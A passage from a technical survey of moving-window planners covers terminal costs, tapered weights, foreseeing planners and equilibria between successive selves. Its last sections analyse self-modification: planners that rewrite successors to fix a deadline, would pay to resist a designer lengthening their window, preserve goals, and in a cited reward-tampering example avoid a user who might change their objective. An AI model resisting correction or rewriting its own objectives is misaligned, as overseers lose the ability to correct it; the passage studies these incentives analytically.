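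Control engineers often combine a terminal cost with a terminal set, a group of states in which every plan has to end. Köhler, Müller and Allgöwer (2023), in *Analysis and design of model predictive control frameworks for dynamic operation*, set out the usual requirements for a system that should settle at a known steady state. The designer needs a fallback controller that works inside the terminal set and meets three conditions:

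- It respects all the limits on states and actions.
- It never leaves the terminal set.
- At every step, it lowers the terminal cost by at least the cost of that step.

Under these conditions, if the step just carried out is removed from the old plan and the fallback controller adds a step at the end, the result is an allowed plan for the new window. This plan costs no more than the old plan minus the cost of the step already taken, and the best new plan costs no more than this one. Adding up over all dates shows that, without disturbances, the total cost of the realised path is no higher than the predicted cost of the first plan.

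The planner may still change its plans, but the terminal cost is at least what the fallback controller would incur, so each plan can be continued forever at no more than its stated cost. A planner that defers a cost beyond its window breaks this rule, because its plan leaves that cost out.

The fallback policy does not have to be good. In the entry example, it can be a policy that stays outside if it is outside and stays in the cycle if it is inside. On its own, this policy never enters and earns 0. With its value as the terminal value and H = 3, entering at once scores 8.95, waiting one step before entering scores 8.05 and staying outside scores 0, so the planner enters immediately.

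The main burden is designing the terminal cost and set. For a steady state, engineers can approximate the system near that state with a linear one and use it to calculate a suitable terminal cost and set. They have to repeat the calculation when the target changes, unless they have a formula that covers all possible targets. Hamze and colleagues explain that they could not use a terminal set because no controller can guarantee that the truck stays in a safe set of states when other drivers are free to move into the space around it. *Improving greenhouse fruit-production control by integrating reinforcement learning* (2026) avoids the hand calculation for a tomato greenhouse. A trained policy runs forward to the end of the window, and the state it reaches determines the terminal region. The planner then looks for a better path to that region and uses the policy's own path if it finds none.

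### Terminal costs for cycles

A planner can still wait forever even if its plan must end on the best cycle, as an earlier counterexample showed, because it can lower its planned cost by choosing where the window cuts the cycle. *On stability and non-averaged performance of economic MPC with terminal conditions* (Mair, Schwenkel and colleagues, 2026) removes this advantage with a terminal cost. It measures every cost relative to the cycle's average and gives each state on the cycle its own terminal cost. The terminal cost falls from one state to the next by exactly the amount that the step's cost exceeds the average.

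In Müller and Grüne's first counterexample with ε = 0.5, moving from state 0 to state 1 is free, moving back costs 1.5, and the average is 0.75. If the terminal cost of state 0 is 0, that of state 1 has to be 0.75. With a window of three steps, the planner at −1 can now compare its options fairly:

- Moving at once costs 1 + 0 + 1.5 and ends in state 0, for a total of 2.5.
- Waiting one step costs 1 + 1 + 0 and ends in state 1, for a total of 2.75.

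The planner moves immediately because waiting costs 0.25 more, the difference between the cost of 1 for staying put and the cycle's average cost of 0.75. The same method fixes the counterexample in which a planner had to end on the cycle but still waited forever. With the two-step window in that counterexample, waiting costs 1 and joining the cycle immediately costs ε/2.

Mair and colleagues prove that, under conditions that include strict dissipativity, the realised path converges to the best cycle. Unlike most earlier results, theirs also covers cycles that pass through the same state more than once. In their example, the best cycle runs through −1, 0, 1 and back to 0. At 0 the planner is indifferent between going up and going down, so it may visit the two sides in any order while taking only steps that are on the cycle.

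Mair and colleagues also bound the cost of reaching the cycle. Earlier guarantees for cycles concern the long-run average, which ignores any one-time loss, however large. The total cost doesn't work as a measure either, because it never settles. In the counterexample, the running total, measured relative to the average, alternates between −0.75 and 0. They therefore average the running totals (Cesàro summation), which gives −0.375 here. By this measure, the cost of the realised path exceeds the best possible by at most an error that vanishes as the window grows. This second guarantee requires a cycle that visits each state only once.

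If the designer knows the best cycle, they can calculate the terminal costs on it by subtraction, as above. Otherwise, an iterative calculation can approximate them, but then the planner is only guaranteed to end up near the cycle, and the limit on the total cost no longer applies.

Older designs fixed the exact state in which the plan had to end at each date. Schwenkel and colleagues show that this can cause problems in a system whose best cycle has two steps. If the planner starts on the cycle but out of step with the schedule, it needs a window of at least 20 steps to find any permissible plan. That plan leaves the best cycle and later rejoins it shifted by one step, which considerably worsens performance.

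### Carrying out several steps before replanning

A designer can also leave the objective alone and make the planner replan less often. In the entry example with H = 3, the plan made at date 1 is to wait one step and then enter. If the planner carries out both steps before replanning, it enters at date 2 and can't leave the cycle afterwards. The realised path is worth 8.05. The planner loses 0.89 through the delay, whereas it loses 8.95 if it replans at every step.

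Müller and Grüne prove that if a system's best long-run behaviour is a cycle of P steps, a planner that carries out P steps of each plan has an average cost that approaches the best possible as the window grows. The proof requires conditions on dissipativity and on how easily the planner can steer the system near the cycle. After P steps on the cycle, the system is back in the same state, so the next plan ends at the same point of the cycle as the last one, and the planner gains nothing by shifting that point.

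Carrying out several steps without measuring is risky if something unexpected happens. Müller and Grüne suggest a variant that measures and replans at every step but shrinks the window from N steps to N−1 and so on, returning it to N after P steps. Without disturbances, the two methods produce the same path. The end of the window stays fixed for P steps, which removes the reason for reversals during that time. Reversals can still occur when the end moves.

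The designer has to know P. The planner also carries out the poor first steps of its plans, so it may perform very badly on the way to the cycle even if its long-run average is excellent.

Outside problems with cycles, replanning less often can do harm. In the stock example, replanning always leads the planner to save more than it had intended. If it carries out two steps at a time, it consumes 43.1 units by the end of date 2 instead of 39.3, and if it carries out all five, it has nothing left for date 6. In the two-reward example, the outcome depends on when the planner replans. If it carries out two steps at a time, it replans at date 5 and gets the 15 units. If it carries out three at a time, it plans at date 4 and not again until date 7, and takes the 10. The planner with the deferred bill doesn't benefit from replanning less often, since every step of its plan is to pay the fee.

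### Weights that taper to zero

Schwenkel and colleagues make the edge of the window less abrupt by multiplying the reward at delay n by (H−n)/H. With H = 3, the multipliers are 1, 2/3 and 1/3.

A linear taper helps prevent postponement because it is the same as averaging the scores for all window lengths from 1 to H. In the entry example, entering at once scores −1.00, 1.70 and 0.89 over one, two and three dates, an average of 0.53. Waiting one step scores 0, −0.90 and 1.53, an average of 0.21. Waiting is ahead by 1.00 over one date and by 0.64 over three, but entering is ahead by 2.60 over two, more than those leads combined. The planner therefore enters at once, as it does for every window of two or more dates, including the windows of 3, 5 and 7 dates that failed without the taper.

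For problems without discounting, Schwenkel and colleagues prove that the planner's long-run average cost exceeds the best possible by at most an error that vanishes as the window grows. With one more continuity condition, the planner also ends up near the best cycle and stays there. The designer does not need to know the cycle or its length, so the method keeps working if costs change while the system is running. An exponential discount would not work in place of the taper, because its total weight stays limited however long the window is, so the gains from being on the cycle may never outweigh the cost of reaching it. For the same reason, the guarantee does not cover the entry example, which combines a taper with γ = 0.9.

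Their main numerical test is an oscillator whose best cycle takes six steps. Without a taper, the planner never leaves its starting point for windows of 15, 21, 27 steps and so on. With the taper, it reaches the best average cost for every window of 15 or more. Carrying out six steps at a time achieves this for windows of 11 or more, but the tapered planner usually reaches the cycle at lower cost.

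The taper does much worse on the investment problem discussed earlier, where the best long-run behaviour is a steady state. To come within about one billionth of the best average, an ordinary window needs 9 steps and a tapered one needs 10,000. The ordinary window already caused little loss on this problem, and the taper makes the shortfall shrink roughly with the inverse square of the window length instead of exponentially.

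In follow-up work, Schwenkel and colleagues allow the weights to take other shapes, provided that they fall continuously to zero and keep the same shape at every window length. They compare several shapes in another system with a two-step cycle.

| Method | Windows that reach the best average cost |
|---|---|
| No taper | 3 only |
| Linear taper | 11 or more |
| Quadratic taper | 9 or more |
| Full weight for the first half, then linear | 7 or more |
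| Two steps carried out per plan | 3 or more |

The condition on shape matters because, if the weights fall only at every second step, the planner in Müller and Grüne's first counterexample again waits forever, now for every window length.

### What the taper does to other plans

The tapered weights are still inconsistent by Lattimore and Hutter's definition. With H = 5 and γ = 0.95 they are 1, 0.76, 0.54, 0.34 and 0.16, and a date's weight still rises from zero to a positive value when it enters the window. The ranking of two rewards can now change even when both are inside the window, because each further step of delay reduces the weight by a larger proportion than the one before.

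In the two-reward example, this does worse than the plain window. At date 5 the 10 units score 7.6 and the 15 units score 2.4. At date 6 they score 10 and 5.1, so the planner takes the 10 units and loses 2.2 in present value. It would need a window of 14 dates to end up with the 15 units, and 19 to prefer them from date 1. Keeping full weight for the first half of the window helps here, because the 15 units then score 10.3 at date 6, just enough for the planner to switch to them then.

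A taper gives later dates less weight, so it makes every problem of short-sightedness worse. In the stock example, the planner with a taper consumes 35.6 per cent of its stock at each date instead of 22.1 per cent. The planner with the deferred bill pays only once its window reaches 30 dates, compared with 14 without the taper. Tapering corrects planners that exploit the position of the window's edge, but only a longer window or a terminal value helps those that overlook what lies beyond it.

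### The options compared

The losses in the table are discounted to date 1. In the two-reward example, the planner does not have to commit itself early.

| Change | Are reversals still possible? | Loss in entry example, H = 3 | Loss in two-reward example, H = 5 | What the designer needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | yes | 8.95 | 0 | nothing |
| Exact terminal value | no | 0 | 0 | the solution of the infinite problem |
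| Learned terminal value | yes | depends on the error | depends on the error | training that covers the states the planner will reach |
| Terminal value from a fallback policy | yes | 0 | 0 | a policy that can continue from the end of every plan |
| Two steps carried out per plan | only when a new plan is due | 0.89 | 0 | the length of the best cycle |
| Linear taper | yes | 0 | 2.2 | a longer window |
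| Taper over the second half only | yes | 0 | 0 | a somewhat longer window |

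## A planner that predicts its own replanning

The planners in the examples so far are naive, meaning that at every date each expects to carry out the plan it has just made. The planner that waits forever to enter the cycle makes this mistake at every date. A foreseeing planner predicts that it will replan tomorrow, with a window that reaches one date further, and takes this into account today. Economists call such a planner "sophisticated".

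Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* describes two strategies for someone who expects to change their mind, as *Variance strikes back* (2025) explains. Precommitment means fixing the plan now and preventing later changes. Consistent planning means choosing the best plan among those that one will actually follow. This requires correctly predicting later choices, but not a way to bind them.

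### A game between successive selves

Economists work out what a foreseeing planner does by treating it as a series of players, called selves, one for each date. The self at date k chooses only the action for that date and scores the path over its own window, dates k to k+H−1. The selves are in a subgame-perfect equilibrium ("equilibrium" from here on) if, after any history, none of them could raise its own score by changing its action while the others keep to their decision rules.

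Lattimore and Hutter give a small example with three dates. At date 1 the agent can take a reward of 4 and get nothing afterwards, or take 1 and choose again at date 2. At date 2 it can take 3 and stop, or take 1 and get another 3 at date 3. The date-1 self gives dates 1, 2 and 3 weights of 2, 1 and 2. The date-2 self gives dates 2 and 3 weights of 3 and 1.

The date-1 self prefers the rewards 1, 1 and 3, which score 9 by its weights, to taking the 4, which scores 8. But the date-2 self prefers to take 3 at once, which scores 9 by its own weights, against 6 for following the date-1 plan. A naive agent doesn't expect this switch, so it ends up with a score of 5 by the date-1 weights instead of the 9 it planned for. An agent that foresees the switch works backwards from the last choice and takes the 4.

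### The entry example with foresight

In the entry example with H = 3, the present self's best action depends on what the next two selves would do if it waited.

| What the later selves do | Score for waiting now | Score for entering now |
|---|---|---|
| The next self enters | 1.53 | 0.89 |
| The next self waits and the one after enters | −0.81 | 0.89 |
| Neither enters | 0 | 0.89 |

The present self waits if the next self would enter, and enters in the other two cases. A rule that prescribes the same action with certainty at every date therefore cannot be an equilibrium. If every self were to enter, each would prefer to leave it to the next, and if every self were to wait, each would prefer to enter.

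An alternating rule is an equilibrium. If the selves at odd dates enter and the selves at even dates wait, each self is doing the best it can given the others. The planner then enters at date 1, and the realised path is worth 8.95. The reverse rule is also an equilibrium, under which the planner waits once, enters at date 2 and realises a path worth 8.05. The naive planner's path is worth zero.

The same reasoning limits the delay to one step for windows of five and seven dates, where the naive planner also waits forever. It does not limit the delay for a window of one date, which contains only the initial loss.

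Lattimore and Hutter find the same alternation in their example of endless postponement, where the reward for collecting at date n is n/(n+1) and the window length H is 2. The example has exactly two equilibria, one in which the agent collects 1/2 at date 1 and one in which it collects 2/3 at date 2. With a longer window, a self collects only if no later self in its window would, so one self in every H would collect. The agent therefore collects by date H.

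### When an equilibrium exists

Lattimore and Hutter prove that at least one equilibrium exists under fairly mild conditions. The agent must have finitely many actions and possible observations at each date, and rewards must lie between 0 and 1. The total reward the agent can still expect after date t, calculated with the weights of any one date, must also shrink to zero as t grows. This last condition holds whenever the weights have a finite sum, so every finite window meets it. The rewards in the entry example run from −1 to 3, but adding 1 to each and dividing by 4 brings them into the required range without changing any choice.

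The proof is difficult because a game with no end has no last player. Wei and Yong (2025), in *A Time-Inconsistent Stochastic Optimal Control Problem in an Infinite Time Horizon*, avoid this by assuming that discounting becomes exactly exponential after some long delay. The distant future is then an ordinary time-consistent problem, and they can work backwards from it. A moving window does not satisfy their assumption, because its weights drop to zero and stay there.

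Lattimore and Hutter instead set all rewards after some date T to zero, solve the resulting finite game backwards, and let T grow. In the entry example, the self at date T waits, because entering would give −1 and the +3 would come after T, where it is set to zero. The self at T−1 enters, because both the −1 and the +3 count. The self at T−2 waits because the next self will enter, the self at T−3 enters, and the choices keep alternating back to date 1.

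This makes the planner enter at date 1 if T is even and at date 2 if T is odd. Changing T by one switches every self's action, so the solutions don't converge as T grows. But the solutions for even T converge to one of the two equilibria, and those for odd T converge to the other. The general proof uses the same method, because some subsequence of the solutions always converges as the games get longer, and its limit is an equilibrium of the endless game.

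### Choosing between equilibria

Two equilibria are awkward because each self has to know which one the others are following. Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the first self could choose, since it moves first. In their example, it would choose to wait. It would also wait in the entry example, because waiting scores 1.53 if the next self enters.

But once date 1 has passed, the self at date 2 is the first mover in the remaining game and can make the same argument. If every self picks the equilibrium that suits it best, every self waits, and the planner behaves as if it were naive. Foresight helps only if something permanently settles the choice of equilibrium. Lattimore and Hutter call the question of how players might choose an equilibrium "surprisingly understudied" and take it as another reason to use time-consistent weights.

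The planner can avoid alternating if it chooses at random. Outside the cycle it is in the same state at every date, so a rule that depends only on the state has to treat all dates alike. If every self enters with probability p, waiting scores

1.53·p − 0.81·p·(1−p),

which equals the 0.89 for entering when p is about 0.69. Each self is then indifferent between its two actions and has no reason to depart from the rule. On average the realised path is worth 8.57.

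Bayraktar, Huang and colleagues (2023) prove in *Relaxed Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Markov Decision Processes* that such a random rule exists for discount weights that never rise with delay and have a finite sum. A window satisfies both conditions. The theorem assumes a continuous range of actions, which the entry example has if we treat the probability of entering as the action. They also point out that only inconsistent planners need to randomise. With exponential discounting and no window, some deterministic rule does at least as well as any random one.

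The deferred bill of 10, with its fee of 1 per step, also has two equilibria when H = 5, but they differ far more: every self pays in one, and none pays in the other. If the next self would pay, deferring costs 1 + 0.95·10 = 10.5, so the present self pays the 10 now. If no self in the window would pay, deferring costs 4.52 in discounted fees, so the present self defers.

Foresight makes it possible for this planner to pay, but gives it no reason to expect that it will. The good equilibrium is fragile because it depends on each self expecting the next to pay. If rewards stopped at some final date, the last self would defer, and so would all the selves before it. The first self also prefers the equilibrium without payment, where it counts a cost of 4.52 instead of 10.

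### Using up a stock

With logarithmic utility, foresight makes no difference in the stock example. Let m be the share of the stock x that the present self consumes, and let m₁, m₂ and so on be the shares that the next selves will consume of whatever they inherit. The present self's score is

ln(m·x) + γ·ln(m₁·(1−m)·x) + γ²·ln(m₂·(1−m₁)·(1−m)·x) + …,

up to the last date in its window. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the terms that contain m separate from all the rest:

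ln m + (γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴)·ln(1−m).

The bracket equals S − 1, where S = 4.52 is the total weight of the window. The expression is largest when 1/m = (S−1)/(1−m), which gives m = 1/S, or 22.1 per cent. This condition does not contain the later shares, so the present self consumes 22.1 per cent of the stock whatever fixed shares it expects its successors to consume.

The foreseeing planner therefore follows the same path as the naive one. At date 1, however, it correctly predicts that it will consume 17.2 units at date 2, while the naive planner predicts 21.0.

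Pollak proved this equivalence in *Consistent Planning* (1968) for logarithmic utility and any discount weights, but this case is an exception. *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent* (2008) explains that the naive strategy is not in general an equilibrium, so a self that could predict its successors' choices would want to deviate from it.

*Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* calls the shared path "effectively consistent" because a planner with an unchanging utility function would choose it too. In the stock example, that planner has no window and a discount factor of 0.779. Not every equilibrium has such an equivalent. Lattimore and Hutter construct a case in which no fixed set of weights makes the equilibrium policy the best one.

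### Other utility functions

Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2024), in *Who saves more, the naive or the sophisticated agent?*, extend Pollak's result to rewards of the form c^(1−θ)/(1−θ), where θ = 1 stands for the logarithm. A planner with a high θ strongly dislikes uneven consumption. They find that the foreseeing consumer saves a larger share than the naive one if θ is above 1 and a smaller share if θ is below 1. The discount weights affect the size of the difference but never its direction. People who discount too steeply therefore do not necessarily save more once they understand their own bias.

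Their theorem does not formally apply to a moving window in an endless problem, because they assume a last date and require a positive weight on every future date, while a window gives most dates a weight of zero. But the direction of the difference does not depend on either assumption, as a short argument shows.

Suppose each later self consumes a fixed share of what it inherits. If the present self saves s units, the later dates in its window then add K·s^(1−θ)/(1−θ) to its score, where K depends on the weights and on the later shares. The best share to consume now is

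1/(1 + K^(1/θ)).

The naive planner calculates K from the later shares that would give it the highest score. The foreseeing planner uses the shares that its successors will choose, which cannot give it a higher score. If θ is below 1, a lower score means a smaller K, so the foreseeing planner consumes more now. If θ is above 1, the scores are negative and a lower score means a larger K, so it consumes less. Dates with zero weight add nothing to K.

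The shares below are those consumed at each date when H = 5 and γ = 0.95. The foreseeing planner's share is the best one for each self when all its successors use it too.

| θ | Naive | Foreseeing | Same γ, no window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24.3% | 30.1% | 9.8% |
| 1 | 22.1% | 22.1% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 21.0% | 15.6% | 2.5% |

The foreseeing planner predicts that its successors will pass on part of its savings to dates outside its window, so it gains less from saving than the naive planner assumes. With θ = 0.5, it responds by consuming more now, which takes it further from the best path as judged by the endless sum. With θ = 2, very low consumption later in the window lowers its objective more, so it saves more to make up for what its successors will hold back. This brings it closer to the best path.

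These differences are large compared with those that Groneck and colleagues calculate for hyperbolic discounting. With θ = 2, their foreseeing consumer initially consumes 0.8 per cent less than the naive one. The corresponding figure for the window planner is 26 per cent. A short window produces much larger changes of plan than hyperbolic discounting does, so predicting them matters more.

The result for logarithmic utility also depends on consumption being proportional to wealth. Groneck and colleagues show that, contrary to an earlier claim by Salanié and Treich, the result fails in a three-period model where last-period income is uncertain. The share of wealth that the next self consumes then depends on how much it inherits, so the present self can influence that share by changing how much it saves. A foreseeing consumer takes this into account, unlike a naive one.

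### Whether prediction removes the window

Cohen and Elliott study a naive planner because they think foresight would eliminate the reversals. To predict what it will do tomorrow, a planner has to consider all of tomorrow's window, which ends one day later than today's. It might as well include that extra day in today's calculation. But tomorrow's choice depends on a prediction of the day after, which brings in a further day, and so on. The window would extend into the distant future, with no moving edge left to cause reversals.

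This is a good argument if the window is a limit on computation. A planner that can work out all its successors' choices can also evaluate the dates those choices depend on, so there is no reason to leave those dates out of its score.

Even then, the argument assumes that the planner predicts its successors' choices by solving their problems. It could instead predict them from its own past choices. In the entry example with H = 3, a planner that has waited at every date so far might expect to wait again tomorrow and the day after. It would then compare 0.89 for entering with 0 for waiting, and enter. This calculation uses no date beyond the planner's window.

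The argument that prediction removes the window fails if the window marks what the planner cares about, because the planner may know exactly what will happen on a distant date and still give it no weight. In the stock example, the foreseeing planner can predict its consumption at every future date and still consumes 22.1 per cent of the stock each time. With θ = 2, where foresight does change its behaviour, it consumes 15.6 per cent. If prediction had removed the window, it would consume 2.5 per cent.

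The selves also remain in conflict. The date-1 self prefers to use up the whole stock by date 5, but it predicts that 28.7 units will be left for later dates. By its own score, the realised path is as bad as losing 31 of the 100 units at the start and then carrying out its original plan. Predicting this does not reduce the loss, because with logarithmic utility it has no better action at date 1 than the one the naive planner takes.

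### Dependable revisions

Cohen and Elliott require only that their naive investor be dependable, meaning that the revised path looks at least as good to the earlier self as its original plan. They compare the two by the portfolio's value at a distant final date, because a comparison at the end of the current window would misjudge revisions that pay off later.

Their investor meets this standard if the available policies are "closed under truncation", meaning that the investor can always sell everything at the edge of the window and hold cash from then on. Every plan can then end at the edge, where its value within the window equals its value at the final date. When the window moves, the investor can still follow the old plan and sell at the old edge, so they switch only to a plan with a higher final value. Since this holds at every revision, the realised path is worth at least as much as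 the first plan.

They illustrate this with an asset that the investor can hold for up to three periods and sell at any time. The investor is averse to risk and looks two periods ahead. Each price change has two equally likely outcomes:

- In the first period, the price rises by 1 or falls by 0.1.
- In the second, it rises by 0.1 or falls by 10.
- In the third, it rises by 100 or falls by 0.1.

At the start, the investor plans to hold the asset for one period and sell before the probable loss in the second. One period later, the planning window includes the large possible gain in the third, and the investor keeps the asset to the end. The original plan scores 0.19 on Cohen and Elliott's risk-adjusted scale. The path the investor actually follows scores −2.49 when valued at the end of the first window, which makes the investor inconsistent, but 0.47 when valued at the final date, which makes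 the revision an improvement.

The entry example breaks the condition because the planner can't leave the cycle. Suppose it could leave before any payment and receive 0 from then on. With H = 3, it could enter at once, take the first +3 and plan to leave before the next −1, for a score of 1.70. Waiting one step before entering scores 1.53, so the planner enters at date 1. When the next −1 is due, the +3 that follows it is inside the window, so the planner stays. It ends up on the best path without any foresight because it can keep a loss out of its plan by planning to leave, so it doesn't have to delay entry.

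Cohen and Elliott think their result partly justifies using moving horizons in risk management. If a position looks acceptable today and the investor can sell it at any time, later revisions will not make it worse by today's standard. They add that a planner has to consider the longer term if its decisions involve commitments beyond the horizon.

Dependability is also a poor measure of how good the first plan was, since it is judged only by comparing the realised path with that plan. In the two-reward example with roads that split at date 3, the planner takes the road to the 10 units and never revises its plan, so the plan is dependable even though the other road leads to 15.

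## Whether such a planner would modify itself or lengthen its window

A foreseeing planner can predict that its next self will drop its plan, but so far it has had no way to prevent this. Suppose it can now rewrite the program that will run from the next date on, including the window and the discount factor. Lattimore and Hutter remark that an agent that expects to become short-sighted for a while may gain by giving up some reward to commit itself beforehand. A planner with a moving window faces a different problem, because its successors will count dates that it does not. It may be willing to give up some reward to stop them from doing so.

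### The successor it would choose

Once the planner has acted at date k, the part of its score that is still open is

γ·(r_(k+1) + γ·r_(k+2) + … + γ^(H−2)·r_(k+H−1)).

A successor that maximises the sum in brackets, which has H−1 terms, does what the present self wants in every environment. The next successor should count H−2 dates, the one after that H−3, and so on, all ending at date k+H−1. So the present self wants its successors to keep its current weights on dates up to k+H−1 and give later dates no weight, which is a fixed deadline rather than a longer window. By the consistency theorem, any weights not proportional to these would lead to a different choice in some environment.

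Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, criticise theorists who assume that an artificial general intelligence would either start out rational or make itself so, and would therefore have time-consistent preferences. A windowed planner that foresees its own preference reversals does have a reason to make itself consistent, but doing so would not make it more far-sighted. With H = 5, the consistent planner it would create at date 1 cares about nothing after date 5.

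When the deadline passes, every remaining weight is zero and the modified planner is indifferent to everything. Lattimore and Hutter's definitions exclude such an agent because they require a positive weight on at least one present or future date. Its actions then depend on how its program breaks ties. In the entry example this is harmless, since the planner is already in the cycle and cannot leave. In the stock example it has nothing left to consume. If it still owes the deferred bill, it is indifferent between paying the bill and paying another fee, and it has no reason to object to being switched off.

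The planner's objective at date k doesn't include anything that happens after date k+H. A designer could therefore start a new window at k+H without making the self-modification any worse by that objective. The resulting planner would carry out all H steps of each plan before replanning.

A naive planner places no extra value on a program that guarantees its plan, because it expects to carry out the plan anyway.

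### What a binding commitment is worth

In the stock example, the plan made at date 1 and the realised path both begin with 22.1 units. After that, planned consumption falls by a factor of 0.95 per step and realised consumption by a factor of 0.779. At n steps' delay the plan is therefore ahead by a factor of 1.22^n, and by the weights of date 1 the difference in score is

ln(0.95/0.779)·(γ + 2γ² + 3γ³ + 4γ⁴) = 0.198·8.59 = 1.70.

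If the planner gives up a share p of its stock and then follows the plan, every planned amount falls by that share. This costs it 4.52·ln(1/(1−p)), since 4.52 is the total weight of the window. The two are equal when

p = 1 − e^(−1.70/4.52) = 0.31.

So at date 1, the planner would give up about 31 of its 100 units to make its successors use up the other 69 by date 5.

The amount the planner would give up to prevent revisions falls slowly as the window grows. It is still about 21 units with a window of 20 dates and 10 units with a window of 40, although by the endless sum the unbound planner loses the equivalent of only 12 units and 1 unit respectively. A planner can thus give up a lot to prevent revisions that do it little harm in the long run. The investor discussed earlier is a more extreme case. Its revisions do it almost no harm in the long run, yet by its five-date score it would give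 up about 8 per cent of its consumption at each of the five dates to have successors that run the company down as planned.

In the two-reward example, the planner at date 3 scores the 10 units at 8.6 and foresees that it will switch at date 5 to the 15 units, which score nothing in its present window. It would therefore accept a loss of up to 8.6 to lock in the 10. If the roads to the two rewards split at date 3, it can do this without any loss by taking the road to the 10.

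A planner that foresees its later preferences would buy the lock only if removing it cost more than 2.9. At date 5 the planner prefers the 15 units by 2.7, and at date 6 by 2.9, so it would pay up to those amounts to undo what it did at date 3. Undoing it would leave the planner where it would have been without the lock, minus what it paid to buy and remove the lock.

The amounts are smaller in the entry example with H = 3. If the planner expects its next self to wait, as happens at every other date under the alternating equilibrium, it enters now and scores 0.89. If it were sure its next self would enter, it would wait and score 1.53, so it would give up as much as 0.64 of its score for a successor that enters at the next step. A successor with a window of two dates, a window of four, or a fixed deadline at date 3 would do this. These successors enter for different reasons, but none can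 leave after entering, so the present self has no preference among them.

All these commitments are mistakes when judged by the infinite discounted sum. The stock planner that binds itself has nothing after date 5, the locked-in 10 units are worth 2.5 less at date 3 than the 15 would have been, and entering the cycle one step late loses 0.89. Each planner also loses whatever it gave up to bind itself. Binding would help the naive planner that waits forever to enter the cycle, but that planner doesn't see the benefit.

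### Longer and shorter windows

The present self may be able to change only the length of its successors' moving window, not give them a deadline. The table shows how much various changes are worth to it, compared with leaving its successors as they are, when those successors plan naively. The size of a negative figure is the most the present self would give up to prevent the change.

| Example | Fixed deadline | Shorter window | Longer window |
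|---|---|---|---|
| Stock, H = 5, at date 1 | 31 units | 14 units (H = 3) | −46 units (H = 20) |
| Two rewards, H = 5, at date 3 | 8.6 | 8.6 (H = 3) | 0 (H = 9) |
| Entry, H = 3, at date 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 (H = 2) | 0.64 (H = 4), 0 (H = 5) |
| Deferred bill, H = 5, at date 1 | 0 | 0 (H = 3) | −5.5 (H = 14) |

In the stock example, successors with a window of 20 dates would consume only 7.8 per cent of the stock at each date and keep most of it for dates that the present self ignores. The present self would give up almost half its stock to prevent this. Successors with a window of three dates would consume 35 per cent at each date, which is closer to the plan. No other constant window suits the present self better.

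The planner with the bill gains nothing from a commitment, because its successors will keep paying the fee as planned. But it would resist a successor with a window of 14 dates, which would pay the bill at date 2. The present self would then do best to pay the 10 now instead of a fee of 1 and then the bill. Its costs would rise from 4.52 to 10, so it would pay up to 5.5 to keep its successors' windows short. Keeping them short would cost it another 10 over the long run.

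In each case, the planner wants its successors to carry out its plan. It welcomes a longer window if the added dates leave the plan unchanged or happen to push a successor towards it, as with H = 4 in the entry example. It resists a longer window if the later dates would compete for resources that the plan uses up. Shortening the window is often safer, because the ideal successor's window shrinks by one date at every step.

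### When an agent keeps its utility function

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) is the best-known formal treatment of agents that can rewrite themselves. It starts from Omohundro's argument that an intelligent system will try to preserve its goals, since it is more likely to achieve a goal if its future versions pursue the same one. In the paper's model, one part of each action affects the world, and the other selects the policy or utility function that the agent will use at the next step. The agent can make any modification at any time.

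Whether it keeps its utility function depends on how it evaluates the future:

- A "hedonistic" agent judges future events by the utility function it will have by then. Its best move is to adopt a function that gives every situation the maximum score. In their example, a chess-playing agent finds a bug that lets it do exactly this, and after that it has no reason to play well.
- An "ignorant" agent uses its current utility function but assumes that its current policy will choose all its later actions. It is indifferent between modifications and may damage itself by accident.
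- A "realistic" agent also uses its current utility function, but it predicts correctly how a modified version would act.

They prove in Theorem 16 that if the realistic agent's first policy is optimal, any policy it later adopts chooses actions just as good as the first policy's, judged by the utility function of date 1. The proof is by induction. Suppose the agent switched to a policy that would act worse after some possible observation. The agent gives every observation a positive probability, so the switch would have lowered its expected score, and an optimal agent would not have made it.

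The naive planner corresponds to the ignorant agent. It has no reason to seek a commitment or to refuse a harmful change. If it were offered a new window without giving anything up, it would accept a window of one date as readily as a window of a hundred. The foreseeing planner corresponds less exactly to the realistic agent.

Everitt and colleagues give their agent an infinite sum with a single discount factor, so it has no inconsistency to correct as long as its utility function stays the same. A moving window changes the utility function from one date to the next. Their model can still represent a window, because a utility function may depend on the whole history, and the length of the history gives the date. With H = 5, the function at date 1 would count rewards only up to date 5, but the function at date 2 would have to count them up to date 6.

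In their model, an agent that does not modify itself keeps the same utility function. A receding-horizon planner's utility function instead changes at every step unless the planner intervenes. Their theorem still applies to a realistic agent that starts with the utility function of date 1 and can freely choose later ones. The agent will keep that function, or something that serves it equally well, so it will change its program to fix the deadline at date 5. From date 6 onwards, the theorem places no limits on the agent, because every action scores zero by the original function.

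A later paper, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), reaches a similar result for objectives that can change between steps. Agents that account for their own time-inconsistency when planning have an incentive to preserve their current reward function. In one of its examples, such an agent collects rocks and avoids the user, who might change what it collects. The window planner cannot avoid the passing of time, so it has to alter its program or restrict its successors' choices.

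Everitt and colleagues note as a drawback that if the designers got the first utility function wrong, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. The planner with the bill would likewise resist a designer who tried to lengthen its window, because resisting would be worth up to 5.5 to it. If the planner had already given itself a deadline, the designer could wait for the deadline to pass.

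### Errors, bargains and goals that lapse

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, show that Theorem 16 depends on the agent choosing perfectly. Suppose its choices may fall short of the best by ε, judged by its discounted score at date 1. A loss of δ at date t lowers that score by only γ^(t−1)·δ, so the agent may accept a modification that causes a loss of ε/γ^(t−1) at date t. With γ = 0.95, ε = 0.1 and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit reaches the highest possible loss, 20, by date 105. This is a worst case, and Tětek et al. stress that not every such agent would do so badly. A window produces the same problem sooner, even in a perfect planner. With H = 5, the planner gives zero weight to losses from date 6 onwards, so it will accept any loss there.

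They also find that an agent with too low a discount factor does not deteriorate through self-modification if it chooses perfectly. It is too impatient, but its successors are equally impatient, so it agrees with their choices. In the stock example, such an agent can consume exactly what the window planner consumes when neither can modify itself. If both could, only the window planner would give up 31 units to change its successors and leave itself with nothing at date 6.

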